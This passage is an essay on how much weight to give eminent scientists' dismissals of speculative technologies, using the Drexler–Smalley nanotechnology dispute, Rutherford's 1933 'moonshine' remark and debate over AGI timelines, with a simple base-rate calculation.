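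The dispute is still open. Chemists have since made molecules that work as simple motors, and some that join smaller molecules in a set order, but nobody has built a general assembler. That failure is weak evidence against the idea, because few people have had the money to try. A funder would have been wrong to treat Smalley's first article as decisive, because it objected to a design that Drexler disowned. But ignoring Smalley altogether would have meant missing his question about the chemistry, which was the most useful thing to come out of the argument. The physicist Richard Jones, who had no Nobel Prize, later raised detailed objections that deserved attention on their merits. jbcarr83 (2008) singled them out as "very sound" in *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, a post on the news site Slashdot.

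### Talking moonshine

Supporters of unpopular ideas like to quote Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the remark in the newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in 1942.

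Rutherford had good reasons for what he said. His laboratory had been splitting atoms with beams of protons, which used far more energy than it released, and he was right about that method. But nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, so nothing he had measured by 1933 depended on whether a chain reaction was possible, and he would have said the same thing if it weren't. His verdict was good evidence about proton beams but almost none about atomic power in general. An AI researcher who says today that current language models could never run a research programme alone may likewise be right about those models and still tell us little about their successors.

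Famous mistakes like this one don't show how often eminent scientists are wrong when they dismiss something. For example, if 50 of 1,000 proposed technologies would work, eminent scientists might dismiss 25 of those 50 and 900 of the other 950. They would then be wrong in 25 of their 925 dismissals, or about 3%. A reader who heard of one such dismissal should lower her probability that the technology would work from 5% to about 3%. But people only collect the 25 mistakes, because nobody quotes a professor for correctly doubting a machine that was never built.

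Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses a collection of examples to argue that important technologies have very often seemed decades away, even to leading scientists, only five years before they arrived. On the discussion site MetaFilter, a reader called zabuni replied that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. His example is no more representative than Yudkowsky's. To learn how often such judgements fail, someone would have to list the technologies that scientists were arguing about in, say, 1933, and only then check which of them ever worked.
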